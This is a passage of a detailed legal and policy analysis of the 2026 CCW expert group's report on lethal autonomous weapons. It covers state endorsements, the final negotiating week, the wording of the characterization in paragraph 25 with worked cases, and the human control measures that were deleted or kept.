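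Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) has the most detailed count. The group monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. It counted 46 states that had expressed support by the end of 2025 and another 26 that did so in March 2026, many of them through a statement by the African Group, for a total of 72. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number of CCW parties among them at 66. In the final session 47 countries supported Brazil's updated statement. Four of them were new, which brought the total to 76 states, including 70 CCW parties.

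Seventy is 55 per cent of the 128 parties, so governments that blocked negotiations would be holding up a majority of the membership.

The 76 states endorsed drafts from between May 2025 and the morning of 31 August 2026. Automated Decision Research calls these versions similar, but the text changed again during the final week, and the count dates from the morning of 4 September, before the group adopted anything. The figure is therefore not a count of states that endorsed the adopted text as a basis for a treaty, though many of the 76 may well do so. It is also separate from Automated Decision Research's count of 130 states, some of them outside the CCW, that support a legally binding instrument in general. Some of the 76 have not explicitly supported one.

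According to the campaigners' figures, 49 countries spoke in March, either for themselves or for a group, and 26 of them spoke at least five times. Of those 26, thirteen support a binding instrument, eight do not, and five have not declared a position. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Two of these five are among the eight countries that do not support a binding instrument.

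### The summer drafts

In den Bosch had told the delegations in March that he had one more chance at a complete revision and would have to get it "as right as possible". He circulated the revised text on 5 June and discussed it with the parties on 19 and 22 June and with observers on 24 June. On 7 July he sent out a draft final report with the June text in its conclusions. Russia had asked for the draft report by early June because its ministries needed time to consult each other before the summer holidays. It had the revised text by then, but the draft report came a month later than it had asked.

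On 11 August the chair circulated another paper, which he called additional suggestions. It offered alternative wording for disputed paragraphs, but he insisted that it was not a revision of the draft report. This approach was cautious because delegations could keep the July wording if they disliked a suggestion. The parties discussed the suggestions on 14, 18 and 25 August. Also on 25 August, Guterres and the ICRC's president published a joint appeal saying that the group's work "forms an ideal basis" for negotiations.

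### The last week

On Monday 31 August, In den Bosch opened the session by reading out the mandate and adding, "Nothing less, but also nothing more." He said that the delegates had the room for 30 more hours and that he would allow no general exchange of views because everyone's positions were well known. According to the United Nations transcript, he planned to spend two days on his August suggestions, circulate a revised report in the middle of the week and then begin to adopt it.

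Russia's delegate said he would confirm the rules of procedure on the same condition as in March, that the confirmation would lapse if any campaign group politicised the work or accused a state. In den Bosch, the chair, took note, nobody else asked to speak, and the meeting moved on without the delays of 2023 and 2024. Later on Monday, Brazil delivered the updated joint statement, and In den Bosch issued another proposal on paragraph 25, which contains the characterization of LAWS.

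On Tuesday the delegates debated the human role in using these weapons. In August the chair had suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". As the United Nations transcript shows, Israel and the United Kingdom welcomed the new order, while Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old one but would accept a compromise. In den Bosch had planned evening consultations for Tuesday and Thursday, but the delegates also discussed these paragraphs on Wednesday evening.

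He circulated the revised report on Thursday morning, a little later than planned. He explained that he had deleted the old paragraph 34, on manufacturing and other matters, after numerous versions. Some delegations could not accept "shall", because treaties use that word to create obligations, but "should" would have made existing obligations look optional. He had found no wording that solved both problems, so he left the subject to "future negotiations on a possible instrument". For the new paragraph 34 he again borrowed existing language, taking it from the CCW's preamble, which every party had already accepted.

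He then gave delegations time to read the text and asked for first reactions at half past twelve. Fifteen delegations spoke before lunch, and none rejected the text. South Korea's delegate, who had heard all week that the group was almost there, thought that "we are actually there". France, Canada and Portugal could also accept the text as it stood. The French and Portuguese delegates reminded the others that they were not negotiating a treaty and so should find it easier to be flexible.

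States that had wanted more from the text were less happy but did not threaten to object. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss of paragraph 34, and Belgium's delegate said, "The only way to build from here is up." Switzerland called the text a minimum and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package.

Russia and the United States clearly expected more changes. Russia saw "another step in the right direction" but said several points needed more work. The United States was satisfied with the general approach and with the text as a basis for future talks, but its delegate argued that the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear when something was not a legal principle. He called this a technical exercise. In den Bosch, himself a lawyer, agreed that the group had to get the law right but asked in French for not too much zeal, according to the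 United Nations transcript.

On Thursday afternoon the group was due to go through the report paragraph by paragraph, with two exceptions. In den Bosch was still working on paragraph 25, and he had reserved paragraphs 34 to 37, on the rules for using the weapons, for a closed meeting that evening.

The group held no formal session on Friday morning. When the public meeting resumed in the afternoon, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had agreed to paragraph 25. Türkiye's delegate put her country's reading of the text on record, since she would not be able to do so at the adoption. In den Bosch then suspended the meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the parties to come back at half past seven to finish and adopt the report.

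When diplomats stop the clock, a meeting continues as though its last day had not ended, so a meeting whose mandate expires on Friday can still adopt a decision after midnight. This would explain why accounts of the adoption give different dates. In den Bosch later dated it to Friday 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the session ended in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) also dates the agreement to Saturday.

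### Who asked for the late changes

A few days later, at the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of changes, some of them fundamental, that "a few delegations" had proposed at the last minute. The delegate did not name those delegations, but Human Rights Watch said that Russia and the United States had insisted on the changes.

The public record fits that account but does not prove it. On Thursday, when most delegations wanted to leave the text alone, Russia and the United States asked most plainly for further work. By Friday morning each had spoken at least ten times in the formal meetings, but so had South Korea, which was ready to accept the text. The decisive bargaining happened in closed consultations. The chair himself deleted the old paragraph 34, saying only that "some delegations" could not accept its wording. Türkiye, which is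 not a party to Additional Protocol I, also had reservations about any wording that might imply new obligations. It is reasonable to think that Moscow and Washington were behind most of the late changes, but no public source shows which of them asked for which change.

Some of the cuts appear to have come late. On Thursday morning In den Bosch was describing changes to a paragraph 47 in the set of elements. By the time Türkiye's delegate spoke on Friday, the recommendations, which come after the elements, were in paragraph 46, according to the United Nations transcript. If the automatic transcripts have these numbers right, the delegates cut or merged at least one paragraph, and probably two, in little more than a day. These cuts were much milder than those in 2023, when, by Pakistan's account, almost everything was removed. Three years of drafting and the chair's refusal to open other subjects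 may have limited the cuts, as may statements on Thursday by Switzerland and others that they would not tolerate much more dilution.

### Reactions to the report

In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result" when he presented them at the preparatory meeting. He said that no delegation had got its preferred outcome and that each felt it had made difficult concessions. He considered the elements important partly because the group had managed to formulate them by consensus at all.

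Austria's delegate said the level of ambition was "quite below our expectations", but called the common understanding on core elements "no minor feat" and a solid basis for the next step. The delegate said that this step should be a mandate to negotiate, and that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the issues left open in the last week.

Human Rights Watch similarly judged that the report does not fully reflect the group's progress, but that the text is still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The 76 states had endorsed fuller versions of the text. The late changes probably did not lose it much of that support, since a leading supporter of a treaty and one of its main campaigners still thought the weaker text good enough to start from.

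These verdicts differ mainly because In den Bosch judged the text against a mandate that many delegations had doubted they could fulfil and against the group's failure to agree on a summary in 2021, while Austria judged it against the draft from a week earlier. "Monumental" is too strong for a non-binding text when the delegations that negotiated it disagree about its purpose. Still, the group had never before agreed on provisions this detailed, and it did so with Russia, the United States and China taking part.

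The announcement also slightly overstated the result. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, presented it as an agreement by 128 countries, according to AFP. That is the full membership of the CCW, but by Friday morning only 53 states had spoken for themselves in the formal meetings of the final session.

The governments that had been most reluctant were content with the outcome. China welcomed the adoption, and the United Kingdom called it a significant milestone. Russia's delegate said he hoped the Review Conference would endorse the report, then told the preparatory meeting that his country's position on regulating these weapons "remains unchanged". He wanted the expert group to continue as a discussion forum, while Austria wanted it to start negotiating a protocol.

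## Deciding whether a weapon falls under the text

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes the weapons to which the rest of the text, including the paragraphs on human control, applies. As Pakistan's delegate reminded the final session, it is a characterization rather than a definition, and the legal consequences come in other paragraphs. Weapons that don't fit the description are subject only to the general rules of IHL. France's delegate saw no legal void in that, but governments that find the general rules too vague had more reason to want a broad description.

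In den Bosch always called the paragraph a "working characterization", and sub-paragraph (c) leaves states free to reach a different understanding later.

### From the December draft to the adopted wording

The table compares the opening of the GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 with the opening the group adopted on 4 September 2026. The adopted wording appears in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the international lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

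| Subject | 18 December 2025 | 4 September 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | "functionally integrated combination" | "combination" of parts "operating together" | Probably broader |
| Capability | "can" | "is capable of" | Same meaning, less room for dispute |
| Functions | "identify, select, and engage" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | None |
| Death | Not in the opening | "in a way that results in loss of life" | The system must be able to kill |
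| Human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | Small, if read sensibly |

The phrase about the parts of the system went through several versions. In November 2024 it was "an integrated combination", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for the US Congress. The chair added "functionally" in December 2025, Acheson reports. Mexico considered that word crucial because it showed that the parts need not be physically joined. Russia also wanted to cover systems whose launchers, target selection and command equipment are in separate units. But the United States said the term did not work for it, and the United Kingdom objected that there was no agreed definition.

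On the afternoon of 31 August, In den Bosch replaced it with the simpler "operate together". Brazil, Pakistan and France could accept this because it still covered dispersed systems. An armed drone, a computer on the ground that analyses its video and the radio link between them can therefore make up a single LAWS.

The same revision removed the word "can". The chair's new text described components "that operate together to" identify, select and engage a target. Ireland's delegate warned that readers could take this to mean what the designers had intended, not what the system could do. The United Kingdom, Russia, Pakistan and the United States also wanted "can" back, and by the end of the afternoon In den Bosch was ready to restore it. The adopted phrase, "is capable of", expresses the same idea more firmly. A weapon with a fully automatic mode therefore has the relevant capability even if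 its crew usually fires it by hand. It is less clear whether a weapon has that capability if the manufacturer has locked the mode in software but a technician could unlock it.

Both versions use the same three verbs, but the change to "and" matters. The November 2024 draft had "identify and/or select", so a weapon could qualify without performing both functions. A later draft left out "identify", and the chair restored it in December 2025. The system must now be capable of all three functions. If a pilot locks a homing missile onto a particular aircraft, the missile guides itself to the target, but the pilot has identified and selected that aircraft.

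South Africa proposed the wording "positively identify" to add certainty and reliability. The adopted opening leaves out "positively", which is fortunate because the word could have excluded the least reliable weapons from the rules. For example, a weapon that often mistook tractors for tanks could have fallen outside the text because it did not positively identify its targets.

### Whether the weapon has to kill

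The reference to loss of life is the only substantive addition to the opening. The December version mentioned death only in a sub-paragraph, under which a LAWS remained a LAWS even if someone used it only to injure people or destroy objects. Russia wanted the opening to include "causing death to a person", because the group's mandate covers lethal weapons. India insisted on "with lethal force".

In den Bosch put India's phrase into his revision of 31 August and met strong resistance. Panama, Cuba and Austria objected that international humanitarian law does not define lethal force. Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon would fall outside the text if a civilian lost a limb but survived. Brazil suggested "physical force". Switzerland suggested "force", which the United States was willing to consider.

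The chair told Russia's delegate that it would be strange to describe the result of an attack, because nobody knows the result until the weapon has been used. Pakistan's delegate made the same point. Yet the adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", describes a result. Taken alone, the phrase would mean that nobody could decide whether a weapon was a LAWS until it had killed someone.

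If the words "is capable of" apply to the whole phrase, a system only has to be able to kill to fall under the text. A drone with an anti-tank warhead qualifies even when it destroys an empty tank, while a jammer that can only block radio signals does not. This is a reasonable compromise. Russia and India got a reference to death into the opening, and Panama kept weapons that wound people or destroy property within the text, provided they could also kill.

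### Who counts as intervening

The December draft referred to a human operator who did not intervene "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identification, selection and engagement. The adopted text omits those words and refers to "a human being operating the system". The change from "operator" makes little difference because the US Department of Defense already defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by AWS*).

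Leaving out the tasks could matter more. A government might argue that a drone is not a LAWS because the soldier who launched it intervened. On that reading the paragraph would cover hardly any weapons, since somebody launches or switches on almost all of them. Italy and France both described the systems in question as working without human intervention after activation. A weapon is probably still a LAWS if a supervisor watching a screen could stop an attack but does not, because being able to intervene is different from intervening.

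### The understandings of 4 September

The understandings that In den Bosch read out before the adoption support this reading of "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript, he said the phrase governs everything after it, "including the manner of engagement". He added that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them.

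China had made the most restrictive of these proposals, which would cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device for marking or illuminating targets, which might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances but, in China's view, should not count as a lethal weapon. India also preferred "designed to", though it did not insist.

In den Bosch answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved highly effective against tanks. Protocol III of the CCW is a closer example. It covers incendiary weapons only if they are "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Some governments argue that it therefore excludes white phosphorus shells made to produce smoke, even though the shells can cause terrible burns. India's delegate acknowledged that the phrase had led to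 disputes, but thought "designed to" without "primarily" would be different. As Switzerland's delegate warned, that wording would still have let a manufacturer's stated purpose decide whether the text covered a weapon. A capability test may cover some of the devices that worried China, but that seems a smaller risk.

The chair also explained the expression "specific group of targets", which comes from an exemption in sub-paragraph (a). In December the sub-paragraph had no exemption, only a single sentence under which a system could be a LAWS even if a human operator had set the target parameters. The draft that delegates debated in August contained the exemption, which excludes a system when the "personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or group of targets. Brazil's delegate said the aim was to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, which guide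 themselves after launch and have long existed. The exemption probably narrows the text more than any change to the opening sentence.

The exemption's reach depends on what a "group" is. The ICRC feared that governments could read it as a category, "such as tanks in general". Switzerland gave the example of all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Pakistan's delegate said this was a serious problem because soldiers usually describe groups of targets by their characteristics, and the same sub-paragraph provides that setting such characteristics does not take a weapon out of the text. If a group defined that way also qualified for the exemption, the sub-paragraph would contradict itself.

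The ICRC and several states wanted to change the phrase to "group of specific targets". In den Bosch refused because this would treat every member of the group as an individual target and make the word "group" superfluous. Instead, he recorded his understanding that a specific group is one the attackers have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation". Under this understanding, the exemption does not apply if they give the system a category and it works out which objects to attack. Pakistan had asked him on the first day of the session to record something close to this.

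The chair then asked whether anyone wanted to speak. Only Türkiye did, and its delegate first said she would not discuss paragraph 25, although she later recorded her country's view that the characterization is descriptive. The silence is good evidence that the group shared the chair's reading. But his statement is not part of the provisions, so a government could later claim it had agreed only to the printed words.

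### A test in four steps

Together, the adopted wording and the chair's understandings give a workable test:

1. Identify the weapon and the components operating with it.
2. Check whether this combination can kill a person. The purpose of the design and the outcome of a particular attack do not matter.
3. Check whether it can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a person operating it. If it cannot do all three, it is not a LAWS.
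4. Check whether the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have picked the specific target or group of targets themselves. If so, the exemption applies. If they have only set an area, a category or a list of characteristics, it does not.

An engineer could complete the first three steps in peacetime, but the last step depends on the attack. The table applies the test to five cases.

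| Case | Can it kill? | Can it perform all three functions alone? | Have the attackers picked the target? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition told to strike any tank in an area | Yes | Yes | No | Covered |
| Same munition sent against one identified column | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not covered, but uncertain after a long wait |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | Covered by the wording, but contested |
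| Pressure-activated land mine | Yes | Doubtful | No | Uncertain, probably not covered |
| Tool that proposes targets for a person to approve | Only with a weapon | No | Yes | Not covered |

#### A loitering munition and any tank in an area

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then usually destroys itself in hitting it. If its operators tell it to strike any tank within ten kilometres, they have set the type of target and the area, but the munition selects the particular tank. Pakistan's delegate called a munition of this kind, released over a wide area for an extended period, "the paradigm case". The text's characterization of autonomous weapons would have little point if it did not cover such a munition.

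The answer is less obvious if the operators know that a single tank is hiding in a small wood and send the munition there to hit "any tank". They have given the machine a category but have a particular target in mind, so the exemption should probably apply. Applying it would be hard to defend if they had only guessed that the tank was alone.

#### The same munition and an identified column

If a reconnaissance team finds twelve tanks on a road and the commander orders an attack on that column, the exemption applies, because the column fits the chair's example of a particular formation. The munition may still select which of the twelve to hit, as in den Bosch's refusal to treat the members of a group as individual targets implies. Bangladesh's delegate disliked the wording for this reason.

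The same unchanged munition can therefore be a LAWS in one attack and fall outside the text in the other. This seems to conflict with the chair's statement that what matters is what a system can do. The two are consistent if capability determines whether the text can apply to a system at all, and the exemption is then decided for each attack. On that reading, a government checking a new munition before buying it should assume that its soldiers will also use it in the way the text covers.

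A weapon is harder to classify when it may strike long after launch. Brazil's delegate argued that a munition able to search for its target for hours or days raises the same problems as one that picks its own target, because the situation may have changed since launch. In den Bosch responded by proposing that attackers must determine the target "and the moment of engagement". Pakistan called this the most important improvement in his new text.

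Other delegations thought it would cover too much. Singapore's delegate pointed out that nobody knows exactly when a missile or torpedo will strike a moving target, and India's made the same point about cruise missiles. Türkiye's delegate said that if attackers had to fix both the target and the moment to qualify for the exemption, many loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons would count as LAWS. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack". According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch ended the afternoon with both options open and invited delegates to think about them.

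The understandings he recorded on Friday cover who picks the targets but not how long that choice remains valid. The exemption clearly covers a munition that flies for twenty minutes to a column a scout can still see. It is uncertain whether it covers one that is still searching two days later, after the column has scattered among civilian traffic. Brazil's argument is persuasive in that case, since a commander who picked the original formation has not picked whatever is left of it.

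#### A ship's missile defence

Many warships have guns or missile launchers that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down within seconds. In automatic mode, the crew decides only that the system should fire at objects matching certain criteria, such as speed and direction. The system then identifies, selects and engages those objects by itself. The criteria describe a category, so the exemption does not apply.

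A gun that can destroy a missile can usually also hit a crewed aircraft, and under the chair's understanding that capability is enough for the gun to fall under the text. A navy might object that shooting down a missile kills nobody, but that objection would be stronger for a system that could not engage anything with people in it.

*Increasing Complexity*, a 2023 report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives reasons to worry less about weapons of this kind. Their users are nearby and can switch them off, and they look for simple targets such as projectiles in the sky. These features should make it easier for a navy to comply with the limits on using a LAWS, but they do not affect whether the system counts as one.

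Czechia asked the group to avoid a reading that would automatically cover air and missile defence or the active protection systems on armoured vehicles. China argued more generally that the talks were about emerging technologies, not weapons that had existed for a long time. The adopted opening contains no exception for defensive or older systems, and the chair did not mention one in his understandings, though states could add one later. For now the wording covers a ship's system in automatic mode, though Czechia and China would have grounds to object. The exemption applies if a sailor picks each target.

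#### A land mine

A pressure-activated mine explodes under any sufficient weight, without a person deciding to fire it. TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) counts mines with trigger mechanisms among autonomous weapons. The word "identifying" in paragraph 25 probably excludes this mine from the definition of a LAWS. In ordinary usage, to identify something is to recognise what it is, and a pressure plate cannot tell a soldier from a child or a cow. This inability is also what makes the mine so dangerous to civilians.

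The debate on 31 August supports that result. The United Kingdom listed mines, which already have their own CCW protocol, among the munitions in use that it did not want the characterization to cover.

However, a mine that uses sound or vibration to distinguish a tank from a car, and explodes only under the tank, is probably a LAWS under the draft's wording. It recognises a category of target and waits for one to arrive, much as a loitering munition does in the air. No government seems to have said so in the debate, and those that rely on mines would surely resist the idea.

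#### A tool that proposes targets

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, two days before the group's March session. The war showed how much AI can speed up targeting without an autonomous weapon. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

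The scale of the bombing and the deaths at the school are reported facts, but AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

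If the people carrying out the attack did approve each target, the system was not a LAWS. It could help to identify and perhaps select targets, but it did not attack them by itself. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* makes a similar distinction, describing software that points out objects to a human operator but cannot act on them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that an earlier version of the rolling text would not cover such decision-support systems either.

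This conclusion does not depend on how carefully anyone checked the proposals. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so that figure does not show how long each person had. An officer who approves a proposal after ten seconds still formally makes the choice. Approval could become so automatic that the officer no longer determines anything, but paragraph 25 gives no standard for deciding when that happens. The most heavily criticised use of AI in targeting that year therefore seems to fall outside the text, though IHL applies to it in full.

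If the tool instead sent its choice straight to a weapon that fired without further approval, the software and weapon would together perform all three functions, and the combination would be a LAWS.

### How much of a sensor network belongs to the weapon

Armed forces increasingly connect their weapons to many sensors, which makes it hard to say where a weapon system ends. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the final change of wording, from "functionally integrated" to "operating together", has made this harder. Under the old phrase, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. But the station and the battery can easily be described as operating together, so the new phrase could cover both.

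In a network, one sensor detects a possible target, software analyses the data, another sensor confirms the result, and the best-placed launcher fires. Different machines may do each of these jobs in the next attack. Sari concludes that nobody can necessarily tell in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

Sari also argues that "capable", read literally, could cover a single sensor or program just because it can contribute to targeting. States might then have to carry out weapons reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. He does not think this broad scope is necessarily a flaw, but says it is unclear whether anyone intended it.

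When In den Bosch introduced the change on 31 August, six weeks before Sari's post, he said that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoided a term that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because engineers integrate the functions of a weapon system on purpose, whereas separate machines can operate together much more loosely.

Some of the debate supports the chair. New Zealand's delegate said the important point was that the components operate together to enable identification, selection and engagement. Australia did not think the text was meant to cover decision-support systems that only supply information to a LAWS. But the United Arab Emirates found the old phrase more precise and the new one perhaps broader, and Bangladesh expected uncertainty about networks. India asked for an extra word to make clear that the components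 must be linked to the weapons, but the adopted opening does not include one. The delegations accepted the new phrase, though not all of them thought it meant the same as the old one.

The wording supports the chair's view on single components. Under the adopted sentence, the combination as a whole must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, so a radar that can only detect aircraft is not a LAWS by itself, however many weapons it serves. The United States had asked for wording that explicitly assigned these functions to the system and not to its individual parts.

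The wording supports Sari's view of which components belong to the combination. "Operating together" does not require that the weapon need the component, so a literal reader could include the weather station. A more sensible reading would count only the parts that the system uses to identify, select or engage its target. This would exclude the weather station and include the radar, and it is close to what New Zealand described. But the text does not state that limit, and the limit does not help with a network in which any of fifty cameras might provide the decisive image. If states turn the text into a treaty, they could solve most of the problem by covering only components that are necessary to identify, select or engage a target.

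## Deciding whether a use is allowed and who must control it

The text prohibits some weapons and attacks outright and sets conditions for every other use of LAWS. On 3 September, Switzerland's delegate said he would judge the revised report partly by whether it kept this "two-tier approach", according to the United Nations transcript. The adopted report keeps both tiers, but each has lost clauses since the December 2025 draft.

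*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), gives the most detailed account of the losses by comparing the adopted report with the draft of 5 June. The table draws on this article, the December draft by the GGE on LAWS, Human Rights Watch's list of deletions and the chair's explanations. "Probably kept" marks clauses that none of these sources lists as deleted.

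| Clause in Box III, 18 December 2025 | Adopted text, 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL | Kept |
| Ban on using LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Deleted, apparently after the morning of 3 September |
| Ban on attacking civilians or civilian objects with LAWS | Probably kept |
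| Duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Deleted on 3 September |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Changed to "control and human judgment" |
| Responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | Probably kept, without "ethical considerations" |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Probably kept, close to the group's 2023 wording |
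| Limit on the number of engagements | Deleted |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Reportedly deleted, though still there on the afternoon of 4 September |
| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | Probably kept |
| Restriction to military objects | Deleted by July 2026 |
| Duty to take these rules into account in design and development | Deleted |

### Prohibitions that repeat existing law

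The broadest prohibition adds almost nothing to the law. Armies are already forbidden to use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. The December draft also banned LAWS "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL", which only repeats the existing rule against weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The UN General Assembly had already reaffirmed that rule for every kind of weapon in resolution 80/57.

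Few weapons are likely to fall under this ban. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military target in any setting. A munition that attacks every large source of heat would be indiscriminate in a town, but a navy might use it lawfully against a fleet in the open ocean. Most LAWS will have some lawful use, so whether they are lawful depends on where and how soldiers use them.

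The ban on attacking civilians repeats the rule of distinction and applies to rifles as much as to LAWS. It concerns what the attacker aims at. A commander who sends a munition to find tanks has not made civilians the object of the attack, even if the munition then misidentifies a tractor as a tank. The most obvious danger of these weapons, an unintended error by the machine, therefore falls mainly under the other rules.

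A duty not to make or transfer unlawful LAWS would have gone further by applying long before anyone used the weapon. In den Bosch removed it when he could not find a verb that everyone would accept. Armenia's delegate regretted in particular that the revised text did not deal with transfers or with weapons being diverted to other users.

### Effects that nobody can anticipate

The ban on using LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" was the most useful of the prohibitions because it depended on the circumstances. If an army has tested a munition only in the desert, its commanders might know enough to use it there but not in a snowbound town, where nobody has measured its errors. Using the same munition could then be lawful in the desert and unlawful in the town.

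The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) put this clause among the elements that the group had to keep. The ICRC argued that the clause and a separate paragraph requiring predictability and reliability together gave practical effect to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Neither requirement is in the adopted report.

Israel and the United States opposed the clause on 2 September, 한겨레21 reports. Israel wanted to keep "limited" and drop "anticipated". Its delegate argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm using the information available before an attack. The delegate said a weapon can be lawful even if no one can foresee its effects, since unexpected things happen constantly in battle. The United States objected that another paragraph already required states to use LAWS in accordance with international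 law.

Austria's delegate found these concerns hard to understand. The clause had long been in the text unchallenged, and in Austria's view it fully reflected existing law. Spain and others, supported by Panama, objected to requests for so many deletions after three years of discussion.

Israel has a point about the wording. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks by means whose effects "cannot be limited" as the protocol requires, and that passage does not mention anticipating them. But it is hard to see how a commander could limit effects that nobody can foresee. The rule of proportionality also depends on the harm an attacker expects. And the clause went no further than what IHL requires in the circumstances, so it did not require perfect foresight.

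The American argument is harder to answer, because if the clause was redundant, deleting it changed nobody's obligations. But by the same reasoning, the group could have dropped most of the other prohibitions. Even if redundant, the clause gave a commander a specific question to answer before launch, while a general duty to obey the law leaves the commander to work out what to ask.

In den Bosch did not mention deleting this clause when he went through his changes on the morning of Thursday 3 September, so it was probably removed in the next day and a half.

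### The control measures

The December draft listed five measures by which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. It introduced them with "inter alia", so the list was open-ended. Much of the list resembles what Guterres and the president of the ICRC asked for in 2023. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that they wanted limits on where, when and for how long armed forces use these weapons, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in time and switch them off.

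#### A responsible chain of command

The December draft required states to operate LAWS under "a responsible chain of command and control". It also required a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the system's identification, selection and engagement functions. This rules out software deciding that an attack is lawful and an officer only passing on the result. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the provision among the key elements to keep, and Armenia's delegate was pleased that it remained in the revised report on 3 September.

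The same clause in the December draft called for "due regard for ethical considerations", but the adopted text does not. IHL permits some attacks that many soldiers would refuse to carry out, such as killing an enemy cook asleep in barracks. An officer could have cited the December wording to support such a refusal.

The legal standard also became narrower. The December draft required compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch says that the adopted text covers only IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch's summary at the September preparatory meeting used the slightly wider phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". On either account, the text leaves out the rules on peacetime policing.

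#### Limits on targets, time, area and engagements

Those responsible for using a LAWS also had to be able to anticipate and control its effects. The December draft gave four ways to do this: limiting the types of target, the duration of the operation, its geographical scope, and the number of engagements the system could carry out by itself.

The group had already accepted limits on target types, duration and scope in its 2023 report. On 3 September, In den Bosch told delegates that the revised measure was essentially the 2023 language with enough added to make it usable. The limit on the number of engagements would have been new, and it is the one limit missing from the adopted report.

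#### Changes to the mission

A further clause required that a system not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters are the instructions people give before launch, such as the area to search and the kind of target to look for. Without this rule, the software could revise the other limits after launch.

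Accounts of what happened to this clause are difficult to reconcile. In den Bosch seems to have kept it on 3 September, when he explained that he preferred the word "material" to terms such as "substantially" because it was less ambiguous. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said on the afternoon of 4 September that her country read paragraph 36(d) as still allowing a system to act autonomously, including to navigate and to protect itself, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Yet 한겨레21 reports that the rule is missing from the adopted text. If both accounts are accurate, the parties removed or fundamentally rewrote the clause only hours before adoption.

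Türkiye's reading of the rule was moderate and would still have imposed substantial limits. It allows a drone to fly around a storm but not to extend its search to the next valley.

#### Deactivation

The December draft said that states should make sure people can deactivate a LAWS in time "and/or" build in a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it automatically. An operator with an off switch can call off an attack if a school bus appears, but only if the operator is watching and the enemy has not jammed the radio link. An automatic mechanism such as a timer needs no link and keeps a lost munition from lying armed in a field for years, but it cannot react to unexpected events like the arrival of the bus. The "and/or" would let a state choose the timer alone and give nobody the power to stop an attack.

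#### Military objects

The last measure confined LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC understands that term to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. For example, a civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops and protected again an hour later. A tank's military nature doesn't depend on how it is being used, so a machine that attacks tanks long after launch is less likely to hit something that has since regained protection.

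This restriction had already disappeared from the July draft, two months before the final session. The ICRC proposed putting it back, without success.

### "Control and human judgment"

The measures were supposed to explain the general requirement that precedes them, which changed in two ways. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS complied with the law. The adopted report calls for "control and human judgment".

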